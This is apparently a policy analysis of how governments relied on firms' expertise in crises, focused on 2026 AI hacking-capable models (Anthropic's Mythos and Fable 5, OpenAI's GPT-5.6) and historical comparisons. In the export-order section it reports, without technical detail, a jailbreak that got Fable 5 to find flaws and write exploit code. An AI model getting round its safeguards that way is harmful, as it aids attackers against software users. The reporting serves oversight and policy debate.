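On 7 April Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. Mythos could also write programs to exploit such flaws, often without human help.

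Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. For flaws that nobody had fixed yet, it published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint that would let it prove later what it had found without revealing the flaw to attackers.

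Anthropic had discussed Mythos with US officials, but it decided on its own to restrict the model. It also chose the first partners, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products and could gain an advantage over competitors without access. Anthropic had a commercial interest too, since partners would have to pay once the free use ran out. Still, releasing the model to everyone would probably have brought in more money sooner, so the restriction is fairly good evidence that the company took the danger seriously.

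Finding flaws proved quicker than fixing them. Anthropic later used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. People still had to check the model's estimates, then write and distribute the repairs. Volunteers maintain many such projects, as they did Log4j.

Government officials became more involved as the group of users grew. In the spring, Anthropic gave them a list of 111 trusted organisations, many abroad, and the administration approved it. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the company later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, according to a source close to Anthropic. Other news reports named SK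 Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. According to the Post, the longer list damaged the security agencies' trust in Anthropic.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that set out how the government would examine models with advanced hacking abilities. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to create a testing process and agree a voluntary framework with developers:

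- The government would develop a classified benchmark for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, would decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, with protection for their trade secrets.
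- Developers and officials would choose those early users together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

Under a further clause, nothing in this part of the order authorised a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model. The clause did not stop officials from using powers they already had under other laws, and the order expressly preserved those powers.

The order gave the most important technical judgement to the NSA, which had its own security experts. Developers would know what their models could do in ordinary use, and the NSA could compare that with secret information about attackers and government networks. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order did not itself define a covered model, and that developers could decline to take part. The order also gave agencies no new money. Some of its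 tasks resembled those in a Biden administration order that Trump had revoked on his first day back in office.

Industry had some influence on the order. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft allowed the government up to 90 days of early access and that some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allowed 30 and added a role for the commerce secretary in consultations. The other changes were small, and *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) called the text nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May. Anthropic later said it had worked closely with several agencies while they developed the approach.

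This is evidence of lobbying and consultation but not, by itself, of regulatory capture. A longer test might find more problems, but it would also delay a useful tool for people who defend computer networks. To show capture, critics would need evidence that 30 days was too short to protect the public and that officials accepted it to please the companies.

### The export order of 12 June

One week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government several times about the Fable release and that officials had not objected.

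Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. It led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger that AI-assisted attacks posed to banks.

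On Friday morning Bessent and other senior officials met to discuss the model. Anthropic says it got a call at about 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to withdraw both models because of a national security threat, with no details. Amodei then argued with officials in a series of calls. The formal order arrived at 5.21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order, from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required the company to get approval before letting any foreign national use either model.

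The government treats giving a foreign national access to a controlled model as an export, even if that person is in the United States. The ban therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had withdrawn both models from everyone.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Congress had not written export law with publicly available AI services in mind, and earlier court decisions had treated published computer code as protected speech.

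### Why officials acted

Accounts differ on how Amazon's warning reached the government. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy raised the matter during a call about something else and that White House officials sent him to Bessent. But a person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*). Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. It did not name them, so it is unclear how many were Anthropic's competitors.

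Amazon's warning is harder to dismiss because it went against the company's own interests. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sold access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so it stood to lose if the government overreacted. In the model of a biased adviser, a warning is more informative when the adviser would prefer a small response. This supports the claim that Amazon had found a real weakness, but officials still had to judge how serious it was.

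Accounts also differed on whether Anthropic had refused to help. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, wrote that Amodei had called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it, and that the administration had imposed the controls reluctantly. Another source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had paused access or moved to fix the problem. Anthropic said it believed there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei had told officials that a narrow bypass was much less dangerous than one that defeated all the safeguards, and they may have taken this as a refusal.

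Albergotti (2026) gave a different explanation in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reporting that officials acted partly because they suspected a group linked to China had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not mentioned this when discussing the jailbreak and the controls. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release.

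Some observers connected the order with the Pentagon dispute, but Sacks denied any connection. The accounts are partly compatible, since Amazon's report was probably the immediate cause but reached officials who already distrusted Anthropic's handling of Mythos. If officials had told Anthropic earlier what worried them, the company would have had a chance to answer both concerns.

### How serious the weakness was

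Anthropic's strongest evidence came from running other models on the same problems. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. It also reports that every model the company tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable did little to keep this ability from attackers.

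Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. The researchers had asked the sort of questions that network defenders would ask. Anthropic had shown her the report, so it had some influence over who gave this second opinion. A White House official told Politico that the NSA had also looked at the findings and that officials felt they had "proof". The officials did not publish the NSA's reasoning, and Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

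The two sides also wanted different standards. According to press accounts, officials insisted on safeguards nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts think no developer can provide this, because every current model can be jailbroken in some way. Anthropic instead combined several imperfect defences, including monitoring, to make a useful attack difficult and expensive. Before the release, teams including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had spent a combined thousands of hours testing the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. But Anthropic had said Mythos was too dangerous for general release, so officials had some reason to worry about any gap in the public version's defences.

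Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The June order gave the company hours to respond and at first came without a written account of the evidence.

### How the controls ended

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. Over the next two weeks, it reviewed the evidence with the government and partners including Amazon, and worked with the government on an improved classifier to screen requests to Fable. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

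On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter from Lutnick that contained the main terms. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Department could restore the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

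Anthropic also published its own commitments. It would give officials earlier access to models that significantly advanced abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would also lend the government technical staff, tell it about serious jailbreaks, join the new clearinghouse for software flaws, and provide computing power for government tests. The computing power would help a testing centre with such a small budget, but the centre would then depend on a company it was meant to judge.

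With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic began drafting a common way to rate jailbreaks. The proposal had four tests:

1. How much does the jailbreak add to what an attacker could do with existing tools?
2. How many kinds of attack does it help with?
3. How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
4. How easily could someone else discover or obtain the technique?

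By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored low on the first test, because weaker models could do the same things. An agreed scale would have given officials a better basis for deciding on 12 June, although they would still have needed an independent scorer. The companies drafting the scale will have their own models rated on it, which gives them an interest in a high threshold for action.

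### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

On 25 June, while Fable was still unavailable, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one led by the National Cyber Director and the other responsible for science policy, had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

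OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, roughly the period the executive order envisaged, and expected that it might need to release the model in stages. But it had not expected officials to approve each customer or limit the first release to about 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI accepted the limits as a short-term step but objected to making this kind of process the long-term default, arguing that the process kept the best tools from many people, including those defending computer systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

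CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source familiar with the talks said the administration had approved a wide release, which followed two days later. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had made changes during the talks, though Altman did not describe them. He thought it was good that the government tested new models for problems.

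The White House denied that it had approved anything. In a statement in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), an official said "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models. This matched the wording of the executive order, but in June another official had said that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration. OpenAI could hardly treat the request as optional after what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

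The informal process let officials respond quickly without a new law, but it also made it hard to know who was responsible. If officials had formally refused permission, OpenAI could have asked for reasons and perhaps gone to court. If they only made a request, the company took formal responsibility for a decision it would not have made on its own.

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

Limiting access to a powerful model helps only if someone fixes the flaws it finds, so the June executive order directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with the NSA, the National Cyber Director and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The Treasury launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the order's deadline. AI companies and critical infrastructure operators take part voluntarily.

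The order describes a process that runs from the search for flaws to their repair:

1. Participants coordinate their scanning, so that they do not duplicate or disrupt one another's work.
2. They look for flaws and confirm that the ones they find are real.
3. They decide which flaws to fix first.
4. They coordinate the repairs and distribute the patches.

The second and fourth steps are likely to be the slowest. An AI model can report thousands of possible flaws in a few weeks, but a busy software maintainer may have time to check only a few. A patch also protects users only once it is installed, which is why attackers could still exploit the Log4j flaw years after its discovery. How quickly users get and install patches will therefore be a better measure of Gold Eagle's success than the number of flaws it handles.

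Before the launch, the Congressional Research Service had pointed out that the Treasury's 2027 budget request did not specifically include money for a clearinghouse, and that the order did not make clear who would do much of the technical work. It also warned that a central collection of flaws and details about AI models would attract hackers. It thought the clearinghouse could strengthen defences if it gave operators timely information they could act on, which earlier federal programmes had often failed to do. CISA had also lost many of the staff who could have helped.

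The 2015 information-sharing law was also at risk of lapsing. Gold Eagle might survive without it, but company lawyers would have more reason to withhold information.

### The testing framework and the September accord

The government was supposed to finish the benchmark and the framework for early access by 1 August, but it did not publish the framework. Secrecy made sense for the benchmark, as it does for the British institute's test methods. It was harder to justify for the early-access procedure, because developers need to know how to ask for a review, how long testing should take and who makes the decision, and none of that would help a hacker. Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for clearer rules after their experience in June.

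On 29 September AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) It was broader than the June order, which dealt mainly with hacking, and covered both how companies managed risks internally and what they showed the government before a release. Like the framework, the accord was voluntary.

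A federal task force later set deadlines for some of these promises. On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

The public can check whether the companies meet the accord's dates. But the companies must hire auditors a month before the standards are due, so the auditors may have to begin without knowing what to measure. The companies will also be the auditors' clients, which could discourage unwelcome findings unless the standards protect the auditors' independence. If a company misses a deadline, the accord gives officials no legal power to punish it, though the June export order showed that they might use other powers.

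### The cryptography findings

By December the companies' models had also found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and state secrets private. Unlike a flaw in a single program, a flaw in a widely used encryption method could affect thousands of products at once, and replacing the method can take years.

On 2 December the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed to the government "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some systems in current use, according to the Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026). The agency urged organisations to upgrade their encryption and warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. A weakness can therefore expose today's secrets even if nobody can exploit it yet. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large technology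 companies issued a joint statement supporting the upgrade.

The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. A pause would give organisations more time to replace weak systems before anyone discovered how to break them. It would also give the NSA more control over the findings. The agency has its own conflict of interest, because it protects American communications but also breaks foreign codes, and a weakness it keeps secret could help it break those codes.

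The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody could assume that such discoveries would stay in one country or a few companies. Her argument is strong if other developers are close behind, but otherwise a short pause might give defenders useful time with little downside.

In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause in the statement.

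## Which arrangements worked and which failed

The table compares all nine cases. The outcome of the dispute over cryptography research was still unknown in early December 2026, but the older cases have clearer results.

| Case | Who held the knowledge | How government obtained it | Who decided | Limits on conflicts of interest | Result | Capacity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y2K bug | Firms, about their own systems | Trade association surveys; legal protection for sharing | Each firm, for its own systems | Public lists of working group members | Few serious failures; unknown amount of wasted work | Working groups ended; the 1998 Act became a model for later law |
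| New York Fed, 2008 | Large asset managers | Mostly non-competitive contracts | The Bank; BlackRock ran the portfolios | Information barriers; late inspections | Bank recovered its loans as markets rose | New specialist teams, but BlackRock again in 2020 |
| WHO, 2009 | Scientists, some with ties to drug makers | Unpaid advisory body | WHO's Director-General | Declarations that WHO kept private until August 2010 | Correct declaration; surplus vaccine; loss of trust | WHO now names its advisers during an emergency |
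| Gulf oil spill, 2010 | BP and its rivals | Supervision of BP; later, government scientists | BP at first, then increasingly officials | Few at first; later, independent analysis | BP closed the well after 12 weeks | Shared industry equipment; tougher rules |
| Covid-19 vaccines | Drug companies and their former executives | Specialists inside government; early contracts | Ministers in Britain; two departments in the US | Disclosure, share sales and investment bans, with exceptions | Vaccination from December 2020 | More British factories, but no taskforce; less US support for mRNA |
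| British equipment buying | Manufacturers and intermediaries | Public appeal; non-competitive contracts | Senior officials | A form covering only the health department and its agencies | Enough equipment in the end; almost £10 billion wasted | New procurement law; stockpiles below target in 2025 |
| US cyberattacks | Security and cloud companies | Voluntary sharing; a review board | Companies, for their own networks | Board members withdrew from some reviews | Good response to Log4j; avoidable Microsoft breach | No working review board; about 1,000 fewer staff at CISA |
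| AI safety institutes | AI developers | Voluntary pre-release access | Developers | Sale of AI holdings; some unpaid evaluators | Companies fixed flaws but redacted evidence | About 200 staff in Britain; $10 million a year in the US |
| AI hacking risks, 2026 | AI developers and security experts | Early access; warnings from companies | Developers, then officials in June | Few that the public could see | Brief controls on two models; their need is disputed | Gold Eagle; an unpublished testing framework |

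No single arrangement explains the successes. Governments brought in specialists to choose vaccines, paid BlackRock to manage assets, and left most Y2K repairs to the firms themselves, and all three went reasonably well. They may instead have worked because the government had staff who could judge what firms told it, because firms did not decide matters in which they had a stake, because firms could share information without legal risk, or because someone published or audited the records.

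### Staff who could judge the advice

The Gulf oil spill is the best evidence that such staff matter, because the company, the well and the law stayed the same while the government's expertise grew. In early May, nobody in government examined BP's plan for its dome, which failed. By July, government scientists were setting the rules for closing the well and analyzing the results themselves. BP had also learned more about the well by then, so the scientists' work doesn't explain all of the improvement.

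The vaccine programmes fit too. So does the 2023 Microsoft breach, which State Department staff noticed because of an alert they had written themselves.

Several cases do not fit this pattern. The New York Fed could not value the assets it lent against in 2008 and still got its money back, although rising markets were much of the reason. Before 2000, federal officials had no way to check most private companies' computers. WHO had plenty of scientists who could judge advice about flu, but it lost trust, mainly because it hid who its advisers were. The export order of June 2026 may be another exception, but the government never published its experts' reasoning, so outsiders can't tell whether the experts supported the order.

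England had people who understood protective equipment, but Hallett found that they were spread across hospital trusts, NHS England and the health service's supply company, while senior officials in Britain's new equipment-buying operation were learning on the job. Similarly, the laboratory scientists at BP's headquarters in May 2010 worked apart from the officials who were checking BP's plans. A government can employ the right experts and still get little from them if they have no part in the decision.

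### Firms with a stake in the decision

BP had a financial interest in a low estimate of the oil flow, and the response went badly in the weeks when BP had the most control. Microsoft charged extra for the logs that its customers needed to investigate the 2023 breach. In Britain's vaccine programme, by contrast, ministers made the final decisions and suppliers had no vote.

Y2K is the clearest exception. Each company had its own business at stake when it decided what to repair, and the repairs mostly worked. Anthropic also decided for itself to restrict Mythos, and probably lost some sales as a result. Keeping firms out of the decision did not guarantee a good result. For example, suppliers of masks and gowns had no say in awarding contracts, and drug companies had no vote on whether to declare a flu pandemic.

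These exceptions make more sense if what matters is how far the firm's interests differ from the public's. A company that left its billing system broken would have suffered along with its customers. In the model of a biased adviser, letting a well-informed firm decide works well when its interests differ little from the public's. BP's interests differed greatly from the public's on the size of the spill, but much less on stopping it. That may be why officials could accept BP's explanation of the July pressure readings after checking it, but should have trusted its public statements about the flow much less.

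The New York Fed falls somewhere in between. It kept control of strategy, but BlackRock's estimates determined what it paid for AIG's assets, and BlackRock had recently worked for AIG.

### Legal protection for sharing

The case for legal protection is based mostly on Y2K, although nobody can say how much the 1998 Act encouraged companies to talk to one another, since they also had other reasons to do so.

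Evidence suggests that legal protection has a modest effect on whether companies share what they know. Participation in the US government's automated service for sharing signs of cyberattacks fell sharply after 2020, although the law protecting participants had not changed. When that law lapsed in 2025, the effect on sharing was limited. During the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, engineers from Exxon and Shell had no special protection and worried about lawsuits, yet they still raised the risks that led officials to postpone a test closure of the well.

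Several cases had problems that legal protection would not have solved. Britain's equipment buyers received more offers than they could read. WHO already had its advisers' declarations of interest but chose not to publish them. Vaccine companies did insist on legal protection, but against injury claims, and Britain might have lost its early Pfizer doses without it. Legal protection seems to help firms that already have a reason to cooperate, but it does little for those that fear losing customers or revealing trade secrets.

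### Published records and audits

Disclosure and outside audits usually came too late to affect the result. GAO reported on the New York Fed's contracts in 2011, after the assets had recovered much of their value. WHO named its flu advisers on or near the day the pandemic ended. The British vaccine programme is an exception, since the National Audit Office published figures on the contracts in December 2020, but there is no sign that the audit improved the deals.

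The benefits are easier to see in the next crisis. In 2020 the New York Fed published the main terms of BlackRock's new contract within days, and WHO named the members of its Covid-19 committee while the committee was still working. The inquiry into the Gulf spill influenced later rules on equipment for closing wells. Nobody seriously evaluated the Y2K repairs, and people still argue about them.

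The records officials needed for their own work mattered much sooner than published contracts did. Britain's equipment buyers could not see how much was already on its way, so they kept ordering. Publishing the contracts on time would not have solved this problem.

### Vaccines and protective equipment in Britain

Britain's vaccine and equipment programmes offer the best natural comparison among the nine cases because the same government ran both during the same emergency, mostly in the same months.

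| | Vaccines | Protective equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Offers to assess | About 190 vaccines | About 25,000 offers from 15,000 suppliers |
| Original deals | 7 | 374 contracts signed by the health department |
| Who assessed them | Drug industry specialists | A chain of eight teams, with many members new to medical equipment |
| Time before supplies ran short | No existing supply; months to prepare | Less than two weeks for some items |
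| Evidence of quality | Large trials, then the regulator's approval | Certificates and test results, some of them forged |
| Who approved the spending | Four ministers | One of three senior officials |

Much of the contrast comes from differences between the markets. Vaccine developers usually had a scientific record that specialists could examine, and a regulator had to approve any vaccine before it reached the public. Developers also had strong commercial reasons to succeed, and according to the UK government's review, many were willing to start production before they had a contract.

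Sellers of masks and gowns were harder to judge. Hallett describes a market in which a supplier's costs could change between the offer and the contract, and sellers could demand payment in advance. Those who understood the supply chain could buy up raw materials or factory time and then charge the government for them. Bingham's specialists would also have paid high prices for gowns in this market. At first, only one or two people checked British suppliers' finances and reliability, and they could complete about 20 checks a day.

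Comparing governments within the same market shows more clearly what organisation contributed. Britain and other governments were negotiating with the same vaccine companies. Britain agreed terms with Pfizer on 20 July 2020, two days before the United States and almost four months before the European Union. Doses were scarce until well into 2021, and countries with early deals received them first. Britain reached its Moderna deal only in November, at least three months after the United States, Canada and Israel, partly because its specialists doubted that the company could deliver soon.

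The four nations of the UK were buying protective equipment from the same world market. England's supply company had divided its work among 11 contracted-out "towers", each covering a category of goods, so it had no direct relationships with suppliers. It had also been supplying only about half of England's hospital trusts. The buying bodies in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland dealt with suppliers directly and expanded without their governments having to step in. Hallett attributes this to the bodies' simpler structure and the three nations' much smaller populations.

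Spending on protective equipment works out at roughly £240 a head in England, £230 in Northern Ireland, £130 in Wales and £80 in Scotland. These figures do not measure waste. Northern Ireland's figure suggests that simpler organisation did not always mean lower spending. Northern Ireland obtained a large quantity of equipment by luck, through a contact an official had from an earlier posting in China.

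Contracts within England show a similar pattern. More than half of those from the High Priority Lane had performance problems, compared with 39 per cent of the others, according to Knight in *Covid PPE frenzy squandered almost £10billion of taxpayers' money, damning inquiry finds*. Both groups faced the same shortage, but the lane contracts came from its most desperate months. The rate was about 29 per cent for the teams that worked with British manufacturers on one type of product at a time.

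The search for Covid-19 treatments may also be a useful comparison with vaccines, because it involved the same industry. In its closing argument to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), a campaign group said the treatments programme was slower and more bureaucratic than the vaccine programme, which it said had more independence and money. Hallett counts treatments among the pandemic's successes, because a British trial showed that the anti-inflammatory drug dexamethasone worked. By one estimate, the drug had saved 22,000 lives in the UK by March 2021.

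The vaccine team was also lucky. It estimated at best about an even chance that any of its seven vaccines would work. The same specialists could have made the same sensible decisions, spent hundreds of millions of pounds and ended 2020 without a working vaccine. The ventilator programme was lucky too, because hospitals needed far fewer machines than expected.

Most observers also regard Britain's surplus vaccines as insurance but tend to call its surplus gowns waste. Britain's seven original vaccine orders came to 367 million doses, and it had used just over 150 million doses by September 2022, including many from later orders. It cancelled or gave away much of the rest. The difference in judgment is partly fair, since several vaccine contracts let Britain cut its order or pay in stages. Equipment buyers had less bargaining power, but they also bought far more than they could track.

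Organisation therefore seems to explain part of the gap, particularly the overbuying and the poor choice of suppliers. It explains less of the high prices, which every government was paying.

### Research on existing institutions

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the think tank Chatham House, compares responses to the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and Covid-19. It concludes that governance after a crisis works best when it can use existing institutions, technical expertise and monitoring systems. The paper is mainly about how crises lead to new rules and international cooperation, but this finding is also relevant to how governments hire experts.

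The 2008 financial crisis is its main example. Central banks and finance ministries already had the authority to act, they understood how the trouble was spreading, and all the major economies were suffering at once. WannaCry, malicious software that locked victims' files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers within a day. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new, but Chatham House argues that its technical credibility let it coordinate the response. Luck also helped, since an independent researcher stopped the spread by buying an internet domain name.

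The nine cases support the finding only with qualifications. The New York Fed had legal powers and experienced staff in 2008 but still had to hire people who could value the assets. Britain's Vaccine Taskforce and the President's Council on Y2K both did well despite being new and temporary, but they had existing institutions to draw on. The taskforce could rely on an established regulator and research networks, and the Council worked through trade associations.

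England's equipment supply company is a stronger counterexample. It already had staff, warehouses and contracts, but the government had designed it to save money in normal times. The pandemic standby contracts were also in place but failed because every country needed the same factories. An existing institution is probably most useful when someone has tested whether it can cope with a sudden rise in demand.

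### Limits of the comparison

Nine cases are too few to separate four explanations, especially because the conditions often occur together. Britain's vaccine programme had expert staff, ministerial decisions, disclosure of interests and an early audit, so its success can't show which of these mattered most. Chatham House drew its finding from only three cases, which it chose because they differed in global impact and in how governments responded. Those cases can't also serve as an independent test of the finding.

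All the cases except WHO's are American or British. Countries with larger state industries, or a different tradition of dealing with companies, may have found other solutions. These nine cases are also unusually well documented, often because something went wrong or cost enough to prompt an inquiry. Crises that a few competent officials handled quietly, and failures that nobody investigated, would leave less evidence.

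Whether a response counts as a success also depends on what people measure, so different verdicts on Covid-19 can both be right. Chatham House treats the pandemic as a cautionary tale because governments failed to cooperate internationally, while Hallett calls the vaccines a success because they arrived quickly and saved lives.

These judgements rely on hindsight that officials did not have at the time. If the 2009 flu virus had been as deadly as many experts feared, the surplus vaccine might have looked like good planning. It is too early to judge the AI cases with hindsight, and it may never be clear whether attackers would have exploited the weakness in Anthropic's Fable model if the government had left the model on sale.

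## How far the lessons apply to advanced AI

In 2010 government scientists needed about two months to become useful critics of BP's engineers, and the well stayed much the same while they learned. Officials who deal with AI may not have time to learn this way, because the models change within months. Staff who can judge a firm's advice therefore matter even more for AI than they did in the Gulf, but they are harder to find and keep.

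### What is different about AI

Only a few companies build frontier models, and they also have much of the computing power and many of the specialists. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, add that these companies face threats from foreign states that no single firm can handle alone. One advantage of this concentration is that an AI regulator could watch a handful of developers, whereas the Y2K Council worked through more than 250 organisations. But it also leaves officials with few places to go for a second opinion.

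The same companies create the risk, sell defences against it and help write the rules. Anthropic gave a draft AI safety bill to a few congressional offices, and it leaked in 2026. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said policymakers had wanted to see its ideas as a bill. One aim was to let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the draft was too weak to justify overriding state laws.

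Officials may not know which way a developer is biased. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in an essay. Two days later President Trump asked when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Its warning deserves more weight if slower development would cost it money, and less if new rules would mainly hold back its rivals. Both effects may be real, and officials would need their own evidence to tell which is larger.

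AI also has no equivalent of 1 January 2000, after which Congress could let the Y2K protections expire. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) describes two other ways AI differs from nuclear accidents, epidemics and ordinary cyberattacks. AI harms often cross categories, as when a cyberattack disables a biology laboratory's safety procedures. Organisations in the older fields also learned to work together over decades, partly from failures that may be too damaging to repeat with AI. A temporary team like the Vaccine Taskforce would therefore not be enough.

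### Hiring, borrowing and cross-checking experts

A government acting as an informed buyer needs fewer engineers than a developer because it has to judge the product, not make it. Britain has attracted about 200 staff to its AI institute with special pay. In the United States, a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year for the government's testing centre, ten times its budget, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Congress would still have to provide the money separately.

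The Pentagon could also use its purchasing power to get information. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* describes a bill that two senators introduced on 29 September. The bill covers companies that hold or seek at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts, if they or the developer of the model they use had spent $1 billion on AI research over three years. These companies would have to report their security measures, recertify them at least every 90 days, and give notice of any acute national security risk within 72 hours. A developer could avoid these duties by giving up Pentagon work. A developer that just met the spending threshold would average about $333 million a year on AI research, more than 30 times the testing centre's whole budget. Government salaries can probably attract enough skilled people to test finished models, but monitoring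 their development also requires access that companies can now refuse.

Secondees from AI companies would have more serious conflicts of interest than most vaccine specialists had. Someone with ties to one vaccine maker could still judge most of the 190 or so vaccines on Britain's first list. An AI secondee would nearly always be judging an employer or one of its few direct competitors, and might own shares in the employer. Secondees could still help to build tests or explain how training works, but decisions about whether a model is safe to release would be better left to people who have sold their holdings, as Ian Hogarth agreed to do before leading the British taskforce. These people's inside knowledge would soon be out of date, so the government would have to keep recruiting.

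Rival companies can sometimes find problems that officials miss. Exxon and Shell did so before BP's test closure, and Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Anthropic's Fable model. But a direct competitor gains if officials delay a model, so its warnings are less informative than its reassurances. In the newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel*, aicentral warns that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when its competitors can release their models. Officials could reduce the problem by asking rivals for evidence that government testers can reproduce, and by making the decision themselves.

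### Whether cooperation on safety needs an exemption

American competition law prohibits companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that an agreement to develop AI more slowly could count as one, because competitors would be jointly limiting what they produce. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He acknowledged that some of this would need government support. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes his request for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

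The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei on the day the essay appeared. Six days later, four paying users of AI chatbots sued the companies, alleging an illegal pact that would reduce the value of subscriptions. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Publicly supporting an essay is weak evidence of a binding agreement, but the suit shows why company lawyers might be nervous.

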